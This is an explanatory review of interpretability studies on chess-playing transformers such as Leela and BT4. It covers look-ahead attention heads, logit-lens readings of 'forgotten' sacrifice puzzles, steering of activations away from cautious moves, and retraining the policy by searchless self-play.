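Checkmates and other tactics depend on partly different heads. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in mate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more in other lines and has little effect in three-ply puzzles. This specialisation makes it less likely that the network uses a single all-purpose search procedure. Many puzzles, including those labelled 122 and 123, do not depend strongly on any one head. Even in puzzles labelled 112, patching L12H12 lowers the log-odds of the right move by only 0.73 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 33%.

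### Two candidate lines in one position

To find out whether the network represents more than one line, Cruz looked for three-ply puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. In both lines, Leela also had to give at least 70% to the reply and to the follow-up. The player's four target squares had to be different, and neither line could end in mate. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these and a few other conditions. Lichess puzzles have only one good solution, so the second line is usually weaker than the solution, although Leela rates it highly.

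In puzzles with two lines, A and B, patching the target square of B's first move makes A more likely, as expected, since that square feeds directly into B's score. More surprisingly, patching the target square of B's *third* ply often makes A's first move more likely too, and the same holds with A and B swapped. The network therefore represents follow-ups to both first moves in a single forward pass, including the move it does not play. Cruz's four groups are small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each, and the effects are smaller than in puzzles with a single line.

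Patching can raise A's probability by lowering B's score, even if no part of the network compares the two lines. The network first gives each move a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, so lowering B's score raises A's probability if the other scores stay the same. Suppose A has 50%, B has 40% and all other moves together have 10%. If patching lowers only B's score, by enough to halve B's probability relative to every other move, A rises to 62.5%. The network could be looking ahead along each line separately and combining the results only when it converts the scores into probabilities.

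L12H12 supports this explanation because it carries information from each line's third ply to the same line's first ply, with little passing between lines. A direct test would be to patch B's third-ply square and see whether A's raw score changes, before the scores are converted into probabilities. However, choosing the highest of several separately computed scores is also a comparison, and a simple tree search makes its final choice this way.

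Cruz did see links between lines in some handmade positions with two different mates in two. These are only a few positions, and in one of them Leela chose neither mate.

### What a search would need

Jenner and colleagues define search as comparing several lines, and Cruz's results partly meet that definition. An engine's search also builds a tree of future positions, passes values back from the ends of the branches on the assumption that the opponent makes the best replies, and needs a rule for when to stop.

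No experiment has found such a tree in Leela. The studies find information about individual future moves on particular squares, which is much less than a set of complete future positions. There is also no good evidence that the network passes values back through the opponent's replies. In Cruz's puzzles, patching the target square of the second or fourth ply has no significant direct effect if the player's moves do not use the same square. Probes can still predict these replies, though they are less accurate for the opponent's fourth ply than for the player's own fifth. Patching is a poor test for replies, as it was in the original study, so the network may still use this information.

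In the AXRP interview, Jenner described one result that looks more like a search. His team set up a few puzzles in which two different first moves led to similar mates. The network still evaluated the position as winning when they disturbed one of the lines, but not when they disturbed both. Jenner suggests that the network computes something like "either line is enough", or the maximum of the two, which is how a search treats the player's own choices.

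A simple sum could produce the same behaviour. If the log-odds of winning start at −2 and each mate adds 4, the chance of winning is 99.8% with both mates, 88% with one and 12% with neither. Removing one mate then has little effect, but removing both makes a win unlikely. The team never turned this into a full experiment, partly because such puzzles are hard to find automatically, so it is only a hint.

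With a fixed number of layers, the network has no use for a stopping rule, at least in the usual sense.

### How BT4 works out its candidate moves

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examined the same question in BT4 with a method that covers every layer. Each number in a square's list contributes to many pieces of information at once, so the list is hard to read. The simpler replacement components described earlier instead use a few separate features, and each attention feature also shows which squares supplied its signal. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of thing. Features averaged 4.15 in the small per-square networks and 3.73 in attention, compared with 2.05 for the original network's neurons.

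The replacements capture more than 60% of the variation in every component's output, but in the worst cases they may miss over a third. The researchers intervened in the original network, so the part missing from the replacements still affected its moves, although no feature describes it.

For each of BT4's top two moves, the researchers took the 100 features whose suppression most changed the move's probability, then compared the two sets. Their first measure, *path overlap*, is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either.

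| Positions | Path overlap | Approximate number of shared features |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Top move leads by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Top move leads by at most 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Random features, for comparison | 0.17% | Less than 1 |

The other two measures show how strongly features influence one another. *Path cohesion* is the average change in a later feature when the researchers remove an earlier one that supports the same move. *Path coupling* is the same average for features that support different moves. When BT4 strongly prefers one move, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling is only 1.8%. The researchers conclude that the network works out candidate moves in parallel.

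That seems right, but the architecture alone makes it likely. Each move's score comes only from the squares it starts and ends on, so moves between different squares naturally rely on different features. A large collection of heuristics would produce the same pattern. The measures also concern alternative first moves and do not show how many of the features represent later plies. If anything, the low coupling suggests that BT4 compares its candidate moves mainly in the final step, as Leela's smaller network may do with two lines.

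### Why BT4 missed a mate in one

The same study examines the position mentioned earlier, where BT4 gives 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7, 28.8% to an immediate mate on h7, and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7. The queen mates by moving from h3 to h7, where a bishop on d3 protects it. The study calls the pawn capture more conservative, although it is also a check.

BT4 represents much of what makes the mate work. Three attention features carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7, and strongly suppressing them cuts the mate's probability to 0.7%. Another feature marks squares that a black rook defends. It is inactive on h7, and copying it there cuts the probability to 9.3%.

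The obstacle was White's own pawn on g2. Removing it raises the mate's probability to 91.7%, and suppressing just the single feature that marks it raises the probability to 90.6%. The researchers attribute this to BT4 giving too much weight to defence. They explain that the pawn protects the queen and shields the king, so the position seems stable and BT4 is less likely to choose an immediate win.

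The experiments clearly show that the pawn matters, but they support this explanation less well. Suppressing the pawn feature added about 62 percentage points to the mate. Changing the feature linked to the queen's protection added only 3.6 points to the mate, and moving the signal for a rook threat from g2 to g7 took 3.2 points from the pawn capture.

The raw scores help explain that jump. The mate's score rose from 2.04 to 3.53, while the pawn capture's fell from 2.26 to −0.79 and the other queen capture's from 1.95 to −2.24. If only the two captures' scores had changed, the mate's probability would still have reached about 72%. So the pawn's main effect was to raise the alternatives' scores. A one-ply search that checked each move for mate would have found the right move whatever the others scored, so BT4 does not reliably perform even this check.

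### Unfamiliar positions and altered rules

Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot show whether Leela is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. Cruz suggests testing networks on positions absent from their training data and on chess with slightly different rules. A network that works out consequences from the way pieces move should do better on both tests than one that relies on pattern matching.

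In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran tests of this kind on a different network. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's preferred moves, after removing from the training data every position with an extra piece from pawn promotion, such as a third queen, or with two bishops of one side on same-coloured squares. The network solved 54.7% of 1,000 puzzles with such positions and 58.8% of 1,000 ordinary ones. The small gap could be partly chance, although the unfamiliar puzzles were also slightly shorter on average.

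The network's tactics therefore carry over well to these positions, but the positions are a mild test. A third queen moves like the first two, and a mating pattern learned with one queen may work unchanged with another. On much stranger boards, with up to four rooks and fifteen knights, 90.2% of the network's moves were still legal, but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's ten best. Such boards may have eighty or so legal moves, so picking a legal move at random would do almost as well. The network's play may be a little better than this figure suggests, because several moves can win equally fast.

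In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces in the starting position, the network was about 240 Elo weaker than in standard chess when it played the same five weakened versions of Stockfish. On Lichess, however, its ratings in the two games were similar, at 1571 and 1550. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and so play worse in Chess960, while Stockfish searches equally well in both.

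The hardest variant was Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The network finished last in its tournament, although it won 107 of 500 games. As Black, it captured pieces readily, which is the right approach in Horde but also a good habit in ordinary chess.

General language models seem to adapt less well. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that the models played decently in positions resembling those they had probably seen in training, but that their generalisation was brittle. Unlike Mészáros and colleagues, who controlled their training data, the researchers could not guarantee which positions were in it.

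Neither study looked inside its networks, and the transformer that Mészáros and colleagues trained is much weaker than Leela, so the results leave Cruz's question about Leela open. For a stronger test, researchers could change how one piece moves and briefly retrain Leela on quiet positions under the new rule, leaving out all sacrifices and mating attacks. They could then test it on sacrifices that work only because of the change. If Leela found them, and patching showed that its choice depended on the new squares that later moves would reach, pattern matching would be a much less plausible explanation. Failure would be harder to interpret, because even a network that looks ahead might not learn how the piece now moves from brief retraining.

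## Sacrifices the network finds internally but does not play

A policy network that misses a sacrifice may still have found it internally. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that in some puzzles, an intermediate layer of the Leela network studied by Jenner and colleagues ranks the right move first, but later layers drop it in favor of another. A 2026 revision, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adds experiments on the cause. Most of the dropped solutions involve sacrifices, and the network usually plays a quieter move instead.

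### Reading a move from every layer

The method, called the *logit lens*, passes an intermediate layer's activations through the network's output stage to show which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. This can work because each layer adds its results to the numbers already stored for a square, so their format stays roughly the same throughout the network.

Leela needs an extra step. Each layer updates a square's list of numbers h twice, first with attention and then with the small per-square network:

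1. h becomes N(αh + A(h))
2. h becomes N(αh + F(h))

A and F are the contributions of attention and the per-square network, and α is a constant of about 2.34. N is a normalisation, which brings the list to a standard scale and then adjusts each entry by learned amounts. Most recent language models normalise the running total only once, at the end, so researchers can send it to the output stage after any layer. Leela normalises the total twice in every layer, and its output stage is trained on lists that have been through all of these steps.

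Sandmann and colleagues therefore set A and F to zero in all layers after the one they wanted to read. They kept the normalisation but removed the constants that each normalisation adds. Removing the constants had little effect, since keeping them changed the puzzle solve rate by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

In the g6 puzzle, for example, the knight sacrifice has a probability below 10% up to layer 7. From layer 4 to layer 8, the most probable move is a rook move to c4 that attacks Black's queen. The sacrifice becomes the most probable move after layer 9, at only 15%, and reaches 53% after layer 12, which contains the look-ahead head L12H12. It drops to 33% after layer 13 and finishes at 71%.

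The output stage learned to read only the last layer, so it may misread earlier ones. If the lens shows a bad move at layer 8, the network may not have found the good move by that layer, or the layer may store it in a form the output stage cannot use. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a separate translator for each layer. But they train each translator to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide cases where an earlier layer encodes a different move from the one the network plays.

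### Strength rises mostly in the last three layers

To measure how playing strength develops, the researchers treated the reading after each layer as a separate player and ran a tournament. They fixed the rating scale by setting Leela's policy at 2292, its rating in DeepMind's tournament. Each player played 6,400 games.

| Reading taken after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
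| Layer 3 | 832 |
| Layer 6 | 997 |
| Layer 9 | 1055 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (complete network) | 2268 |

The rating rises with every layer, but by only 124 points between layers 5 and 11, compared with 1,151 in the last three layers. The same players showed a similar pattern against other bots on Lichess. In rapid games, the ratings were 492 for the input reading, 1,072 for layer 11 and 2,237 for the complete network.

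Part of the late jump may come from the lens, if the output stage decodes the last layers better than the middle ones. But the jump also begins at layer 12, where attention head L12H12 passes on information about future moves.

The last layer drops many correct sacrifices, but removing it would be a very bad way to recover them, because that layer alone adds 598 rating points. With a gap that large, the complete network should score about 97% against a version that plays the moves read from layer 13.

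### Forgotten puzzles

A *forgotten puzzle* is one whose solution is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The complete network solves 88.6% of the 10,000 Lichess puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues released. The study's other figures imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures are forgotten puzzles. In the rest, no layer makes the solution its top choice.

Sandmann and colleagues count a puzzle as involving a sacrifice if the player's material balance falls below its starting value at any point in the principal variation. An even trade does not count, because the player captures first and the recapture only restores the balance. The sacrifice need not come on the first move, so a line that starts with a quiet move and loses material later also qualifies.

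By this definition, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones. The network therefore forgets about 10% of puzzles with a sacrifice and 3% of those without, counting only puzzles it either solves or forgets. Some of this difference may reflect difficulty, since Jenner and colleagues' filter against easy puzzles also raised the share of puzzles with a sacrifice.

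The researchers built a larger set from the full Lichess database, using filters like those in the original look-ahead study. They also required the complete network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves, so the network can finish these combinations once someone has played the first move for it. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they compared with the 23,601 solved ones mentioned earlier.

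In this set, 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice. The filters favour sacrifices, so it is fairer to compare 57% with 26%. The solution's first move is a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of the set, and in 68.3% the network replaces it with a quiet move.

In the study's main example, Black can force mate by sacrificing the queen with a capture on f1. The probability of this move reaches 88.3% after layer 12, falls to 30.6% after layer 13 and ends at 5.8%. The network's top move is instead a queen retreat to c8, at 37.0%. Stockfish evaluates this retreat, like every other alternative to the sacrifice, as losing by more than four pawns.

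Other cases are less clear-cut. In one, a rook sacrifice falls from 88.0% after layer 10 to 12.1%, and the two rook moves that overtake it lead to roughly equal positions. In another, a pawn advance narrowly beats a queen sacrifice that mates in two, 36.12% to 35.99%.

The queen sacrifice on f1 is also more extreme than the typical case. Across the 8,648 puzzles, the solution's median probability is 26% after layer 13 and 16% in the final output. The solution is still the top choice after layer 13 in only 43.7% of the puzzles, so in most of them another move has overtaken it before the last layer.

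An early layer can rank the right move first without having calculated anything. In the queen example, the move already has 46% probability after layer 0, and the three moves ranked next are also captures by the queen. This looks like a crude preference for captures that happens to favor the solution. Since nearly all the solutions are captures, checks or sacrifices, such preferences should often put the right move first in early layers. The lens readings alone therefore don't show that the network worked out a sacrifice and then rejected it.

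### Look-ahead still works in these puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, attention and probe experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The right move still has some probability in the final output, so they could measure how much each intervention reduces it.

Again, patching the target square of the third ply has an unusually large effect. The researchers count look-ahead as present in a puzzle if this effect exceeds 95% of the effects from patching random squares. By this standard, look-ahead is present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test, compared with the 5% we would expect from a random square.

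The attention results are also similar to those for solved puzzles. Removing the attention weight in L12H12 that carries information from the target square of the third ply to that of the first lowers the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, removing this weight has a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the queen example, removing it cuts the probability of the sacrifice from 5.8% to 1.0%. Two of the four other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, L12H17 and L13H3, show a similar pattern, while the other two have no visible effect.

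Probes find the third ply's target square in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Probes on a network with random weights also do worse on the forgotten puzzles, so some of the drop may occur because those positions are harder to decode.

These experiments show that look-ahead is active, but not that it caused the network to rank the right move first. A further experiment tested this directly on 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first after layer 13. Removing the weight in L12H12 displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% for removing the head's most active other weight. Also removing the corresponding weight in L13H3 raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control.

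The network therefore needed look-ahead for its intermediate answer in a substantial share of these puzzles. The true share may be well above 44%, because the same information can travel by other paths. In some of the remaining puzzles, though, heuristics may have been enough to rank the sacrifice first.

A puzzle score combines two abilities, representing a delayed payoff and playing the move that leads to it. A network can represent the later move, and that representation can make the sacrifice more likely, but the network may still play something else. A failed puzzle is therefore poor evidence that the network lacked look-ahead, and finding look-ahead inside a network does not guarantee that it will play the sacrifice.

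### The value output recognises the win one move later

The network's value output rates the position after the solution above the position after the policy's move in 97.0% of the filtered forgotten puzzles. Choosing moves by their value one ply ahead would therefore favor the sacrifice over the policy's move in those puzzles. The value output gives an average 75.6% chance of winning after the sacrifice.

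Before the sacrifice, the network gives a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing. In puzzles it solves, its average estimated chance of winning before the first move is 63.0%. Part of the network represents the winning continuation, but neither output fully reflects this at the puzzle position, so it would be too strong to say that the network evaluates the position as winning but chooses another move.

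The two outputs are at least consistent with each other. If a player chooses moves with the policy's probabilities π(m), the value of a position s should be the average value of the positions those moves lead to:

V(s) = Σ π(m) V(s after m)

For forgotten puzzles, averaging the chance of winning after each move, weighted by the move's probability, gives 23.0%, close to the value output's direct estimate of 21.6%. The solution contributes 12.8 points of the 23.0, because it has an average probability of 16.9% and wins about 75.7% of the time after it is played. The value output is roughly right for a player who usually misses the sacrifice.

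However, the value output learned from games that the program played with search, and the next experiments show that this search almost always finds the solution. A perfect prediction of those games would give these positions a much higher chance of winning than the value output does, so the value output seems to share the policy's mistake.

### A late shift towards safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues propose that the late layers contain a learned preference for safe play, which overrides the tactical solution. To measure such preferences, they used 31 terms from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. Each term c scores one feature of a position, such as king safety or threats against pieces. For layer ℓ, the *concept preference* is

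Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) × [c(s after m) − c(s)]

Here π_ℓ(m) is the lens probability of move m at layer ℓ. The formula gives the average change in the feature across moves, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose one move raises the player's king safety by 20 points and another lowers it by 40. A layer that gives the first move 70% and the second 30% has a preference of 14 − 12 = 2. If a later layer gives them 90% and 10%, the preference rises to 18 − 4 = 14.

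The researchers computed these preferences on 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preference shifted steadily towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

This shift alone does not establish why the puzzles are forgotten. The late layers also play much better chess, and the strongest move in an ordinary position is often safe. Early layers that grab pieces with the queen would look aggressive under this measure simply because they play badly.

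### Steering the network away from caution

To test the explanation causally, the researchers changed the network's activations while it was choosing a move. For each concept and layer, they calculated which direction in the activations would most increase the final output's preference for that concept, averaged over ordinary positions. They then added a vector in this direction to the list for every square:

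h′ = h + α × n × v

In this formula, v is the direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α is the strength of the push (unrelated to the constant in the layer formula). A negative α reduces the preference. To avoid choosing a strength that only happened to fit the test puzzles, they selected it on a random half of the 10,000 general puzzles, measured the solve rate on the other half, and repeated this 200 times.

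Reducing the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best, raising the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. With steering at a fixed strength of −0.5, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the filtered forgotten puzzles, after the researchers removed the few that also appeared in the general set. They had not used the filtered set to choose the setting, so this is a fair test of whether the effect generalizes.

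Random directions helped much less. When the procedure could choose any concept, layer and strength, it picked a safety-related concept in all 200 splits.

Steering can also work from much earlier in the network. Increasing the preference for exposing the opponent's king at layer 2 gave a solve rate of 92.1%, although the network then failed 186 puzzles it had solved before. In the forgotten puzzles this recovered, about three quarters of the right move's gain in log-odds appeared only in the final layer. Early steering therefore seems to weaken the late override more than it helps the network find the solution.

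### How much of the failure is caution?

The steering results are good evidence that something close to caution contributes to these failures. But the same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no discarded solution to restore. Steering may simply make the network more likely to play forcing moves, which are often correct in Lichess puzzles. Still, it recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the same set, nearly twice that share, as we would expect if it also removes an obstacle specific to them.

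Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their concepts were just indirect labels for captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that separated these kinds of move better tended to steer the network better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles at layer 13. Three of the four safety-related concepts worked clearly better than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better than predicted and helped only in the last layers. A bias toward forcing moves therefore explains part of the effect but probably not all of it.

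"Safety" is also the researchers' grouping of Stockfish's terms, and nobody knows whether the network has a corresponding concept. Some of the replacement moves do not look especially cautious. In one forgotten puzzle, the network captures on a7 with its queen instead of playing a queen sacrifice that leads to mate on the back rank. That choice looks more like a preference for winning or keeping material than a preference for king safety.

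The final layer often promotes sacrifices, so a general bias against them would not fit the data either. It more than doubles the probability of the g6 sacrifice, and in another solved puzzle it raises the probability of a queen sacrifice from 22% to 59%. The late layers seem to weigh the evidence for a sacrifice against signs that the move is risky, and sometimes get the balance wrong. The study does not show how the network computes this balance.

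That balance may still suit ordinary games. A puzzle always has a winning move, and it is often a sacrifice. In a game, most moves that give away a queen gain nothing in return, so caution is reasonable for a network that cannot check its calculation. The steering experiments measured only puzzles solved, so the steered network could easily be weaker in full games. A short match between the two versions would test this.

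The researchers also found forgotten puzzles, whose solutions a network finds and then discards, in four other Leela networks of different sizes and training generations. They ran the look-ahead and steering experiments on only one network, however, so the explanation for the discarded solutions is less well established than their existence.

### The training target favours the sacrifice

Leela's policy learned to copy the self-play search, so it may reject these sacrifices because the search rejects them too. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running that search, with its original settings, on every puzzle in the filtered sets.

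On forgotten puzzles, the search gave the solution 93.1% of its visits on average, and the solution was the most-visited move in 99.4% of these puzzles. These positions probably never occurred in training, but if they had, the training target would have favored the sacrifice. Measured by the training loss, the reading from layer 13 was closer to this target than the final output was in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles.

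The researchers conclude that the network is at fault, not the training objective, which is right for each position taken separately. But training adjusts one set of weights to reduce the average error over millions of positions, so it can keep a late layer that usually helps even if that layer does harm in some of them.

The puzzle results show this trade-off. The last layer increases the cross-entropy with the target from 1.72 to 2.22 on forgotten puzzles and reduces it from 1.03 to 0.52 on solved ones. There are 2.7 times as many solved puzzles as forgotten ones, so the average across both sets falls from about 1.21 to 0.98. The last layer therefore helps on average, even on positions selected for difficult tactics. Further training might reduce the harm without losing the benefit.

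### A little search recovers most of the sacrifices

The researchers also ran Leela with its normal playing settings and different limits on the number of positions searched. They compared the ordinary network with a version whose policy came from layer 13, and counted a puzzle as solved if Leela's first move was correct.

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles, final policy | Forgotten puzzles, layer 13 policy | Solved puzzles, layer 13 policy |
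|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no look-ahead by the search) | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

Searching eight positions is enough to recover more than half of the forgotten solutions, because the policy usually still gives them enough probability for the search to try them early. The final layer's bias toward safer moves delays their recovery but rarely prevents it, whereas in a program that plays without search, that bias directly determines the move.

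Search can also fail if the value output is wrong about the position after the sacrifice. The self-play search missed the solution in 49 of the forgotten puzzles, and in most of these the value output rated the position after the right move as losing.

*Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela searched 60 million positions without finding a forced mate. The policy gave the first move of the mate a probability of 7.4% and a capture on e3 15.8%, and 92.5% of the search went to the capture. The mating line also contained a later sacrifice by a side already behind in material, so the line did not look good until the search reached the mate.

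## Retraining networks to play better without search

A program that never searches needs a policy that ranks winning sacrifices first, but Leela's policy was not trained to do that, so Miłosz and colleagues retrained BT4, the large Leela transformer, to play without search. It became better at tactics but barely stronger in full games.

### Why copying a search is a poor lesson

Miłosz and colleagues see two problems with copying a search's visit counts as preparation for playing without one.

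Visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that does not search. Training on them teaches the policy to spread probability over every move worth examining. If a search follows, it hardly matters whether a sacrifice gets 35% and a quiet move 36% or the reverse, because the search will examine both. Without search, that one-point difference decides which move the program plays, yet it barely changes the training loss. The best move may also depend on whether the program searches. A sacrifice that needs four precise follow-up moves can be right for a program that searches but a mistake for one that does not and often misses one of them.

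The other problem is that BT4's training positions came from games between programs that searched. A policy playing without search makes different mistakes, so it reaches positions that were rare in its training.

### Two thousand steps of searchless self-play

Miłosz and colleagues let the network play 1,024 games against itself at the same time, choosing moves from its policy without search. After each ply they adjusted the weights once, for 2,000 steps and about two million moves in total. They judged each move by its *advantage*:

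A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Here v(s) is the value output, which estimates the expected score of the player to move, from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and s′ is the position after the move. The opponent moves next, so 1 − v(s′) is the estimate for the player who just moved. If the sacrificing player's estimated score is 0.6 before a queen sacrifice and 1.0 after it, the advantage is 0.4, and training makes the sacrifice more likely.

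This kind of training can feed on itself. It favours moves that already look good until the policy stops trying the others, and a move that the policy never tries cannot earn a reward. The usual remedy is an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability evenly. But most legal moves in chess are bad, so much of this exploration goes to waste. Miłosz and colleagues instead penalised the policy for dropping moves that the original network considered promising. The full loss is

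L = −E[A log π(a)] + β E[D(π₀ ‖ π)] + 0.2 L_v

D(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(m) log(π₀(m) / π(m))

π is the new policy, π₀ is the frozen original, a is the move played, and E is an average over the positions in the games. L_v is the error of the value output, and β, usually 0.01, sets the strength of the penalty D.

Suppose the original policy gives a safe move 60%, a sacrifice 30% and everything else 10%. If the new policy cuts the sacrifice to 1% and gives the difference to the safe move, D is 0.78. If it cuts the sacrifice to 0.01%, D rises to 2.16, and D grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Language-model developers commonly use the version of this penalty with π₀ and π swapped. In this example, the swapped penalty would be 0.32 at 1% and 0.36 at 0.01%, so it does little to stop the policy from dropping the sacrifice completely. It mainly penalizes the policy for adopting moves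 to which the original network gave low probability.

The team also tested two ways of choosing moves during self-play. With fixed randomness, the program samples each move from the policy's probabilities. With adaptive randomness, it almost always plays the top move when the value output indicates a near-certain result, and samples more randomly when the result is uncertain.

### Better tactics, almost the same strength

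The table shows the main results for play without search. All self-play versions used adaptive randomness unless marked otherwise.

| Training | 100,000 puzzles | Puzzles rated 2400 or more | Mate in 4 | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BT4 | 93.9% | 60.0% | 77.2% | – |
| Self-play, no penalty | 94.1% | 60.5% | 79.2% | +10 |
| Self-play, entropy bonus | 94.9% | 62.3% | 81.6% | −6 |
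| Self-play, swapped penalty | 94.8% | 62.7% | 81.3% | +16 |
| Self-play, penalty for dropping moves | 94.9% | 62.7% | 81.4% | +12 |
| The same, fixed randomness | 94.7% | 62.2% | 81.1% | +17 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.8% | 68.0% | – | −258 |

The tactical improvement is small but clear, because the margin of error on the 100,000 puzzles is only about 0.15 points. The gain in strength is much less certain. The best version scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original, a gain of 17 Elo with a margin of error of about 8 points. Miłosz and colleagues warn that picking the best of many versions makes the winner look better than it is. They also trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

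The advantage formula compares the value output before and after a move, much as one-ply value play does for every legal move. Training therefore teaches the policy to find in one pass some of the moves that one-ply value play would find. On the smaller set of 10,000 puzzles, retraining raised the policy's score from 93.5% to 94.7%, about a third of the way to Monroe and colleagues' one-ply result. It closed less than a fifth of the Elo gap between the two methods. Longer training might close more of the gap, but Miłosz and colleagues stopped at 2,000 steps.

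### What happens without the penalty

The penalty barely changed which move the policy ranked first, but it substantially changed the probabilities it assigned to moves. The next table gives the chance that the program plays a whole solution when it draws every move from these probabilities.

| Training | Mate in 1 | Mate in 4 | Mate in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BT4 | 0.915 | 0.344 | 0.161 |
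| No penalty | 0.993 | 0.107 | 0.011 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.399 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Swapped penalty | 0.978 | 0.370 | 0.126 |
| Penalty for dropping moves | 0.954 | 0.411 | 0.169 |

Without any penalty, the chance of playing a full mate in five falls to 0.07 of its original value. This figure is again based on geometric means, which solutions with near-zero probability pull down. The network's top choices solved more mates in four than before, so the drop does not mean that it lost the ability to mate. On the puzzles rated 2400 or more, the ordinary average doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, while the geometric mean fell from 0.199 to 0.010. Training had pushed the probabilities of many solutions close to 1 and those of others close to 0.

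Its opening play collapsed in the same way. From the starting position, it gave one four-ply sequence 99.9% of the probability. Covering 95% of the probability takes about 22,000 sequences for the original network and about 1,400 for the version with the penalty.

The lost probabilities would not affect the play of a program that always chooses its top move. They do matter for further training, which can only reward moves that the program tries, and for any search that uses the policy to decide which moves to examine. With the entropy bonus, the correct move usually still ranks first but loses much of its probability to bad moves.

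### Retraining promotes near misses

The version with the penalty and adaptive randomness solved 1,405 puzzles that the original failed, but failed 383 that the original solved. Miłosz and colleagues also checked whether retraining corrected the original's move in each of the 6,840 positions where it was wrong. The ranges in the table cover the version with adaptive randomness and the one with the swapped penalty.

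| Original probability of the correct move | Positions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | None |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | About 41% |

Retraining corrected 29% of the errors where the right move had been the network's second choice, 11% where it had been third, and about 5% where it had been fourth or fifth. It corrected none where the right move had ranked sixth or lower. In a typical corrected position, the wrong move had led the right one by only 6.5 percentage points.

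When retraining corrects the network's move in a position, the network usually becomes much more confident in the new move, whose probability rises by 36 percentage points on average. Retraining can also make the network more confident in a wrong move. In one puzzle, several knight moves uncover a check from another piece, but only the one that also gives check with the knight leads to mate. Retraining raised the probability of a different knight move, which loses, from 31% to 60%.

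These results give little reason to think that the network learned to look further ahead. Retraining mostly reordered moves that the network already rated highly. Its value estimates also changed little. In the corrected positions, its estimated chance of winning exceeded its chance of losing by a median of 0.02 before retraining and 0.08 after. The retrained network plays the winning move in these positions but still rates them as roughly even. The gain on mates in four could come from better foresight, better use of existing foresight, or a stronger general preference for forcing moves.

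### Did training reduce the network's caution?

Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that their training undoes the late preference for safe moves that Sandmann and colleagues found in a smaller Leela network. The method should work well on forgotten puzzles, because the correct move usually keeps enough probability for the network to try it in self-play, and the value output usually indicates a win once the move is played. The training also changed the last layer, where many correct moves lose their lead, faster than the earlier layers.

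But nobody has looked inside the retrained network. The corrected positions may not be forgotten puzzles, because a move that narrowly misses being BT4's final choice may never have been its top choice at an earlier layer. Researchers could settle this by applying the logit lens to BT4 before and after retraining. If the conjecture is right, most of the corrected moves should already rank first at an intermediate layer of the original network, and the late layers of the retrained network should no longer demote them.

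Steering cut the smaller network's puzzle failures by about a third, while retraining cut BT4's by about a sixth. The networks and puzzle sets differ, so this is only a rough comparison. Retraining may have corrected a smaller share because self-play takes place in ordinary positions, where a cautious move is often correct, a constraint that does not apply to steering.

### Training on puzzles alone

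To test tactical training directly, Miłosz and colleagues gave another copy of BT4 the same number of training steps on puzzle solutions, without self-play. They removed the test puzzles from the training set. This copy made by far the largest tactical gains, reaching 96.8% on the general puzzles and 68.0% on the hard ones. But it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original, winning 169 and drawing 101.

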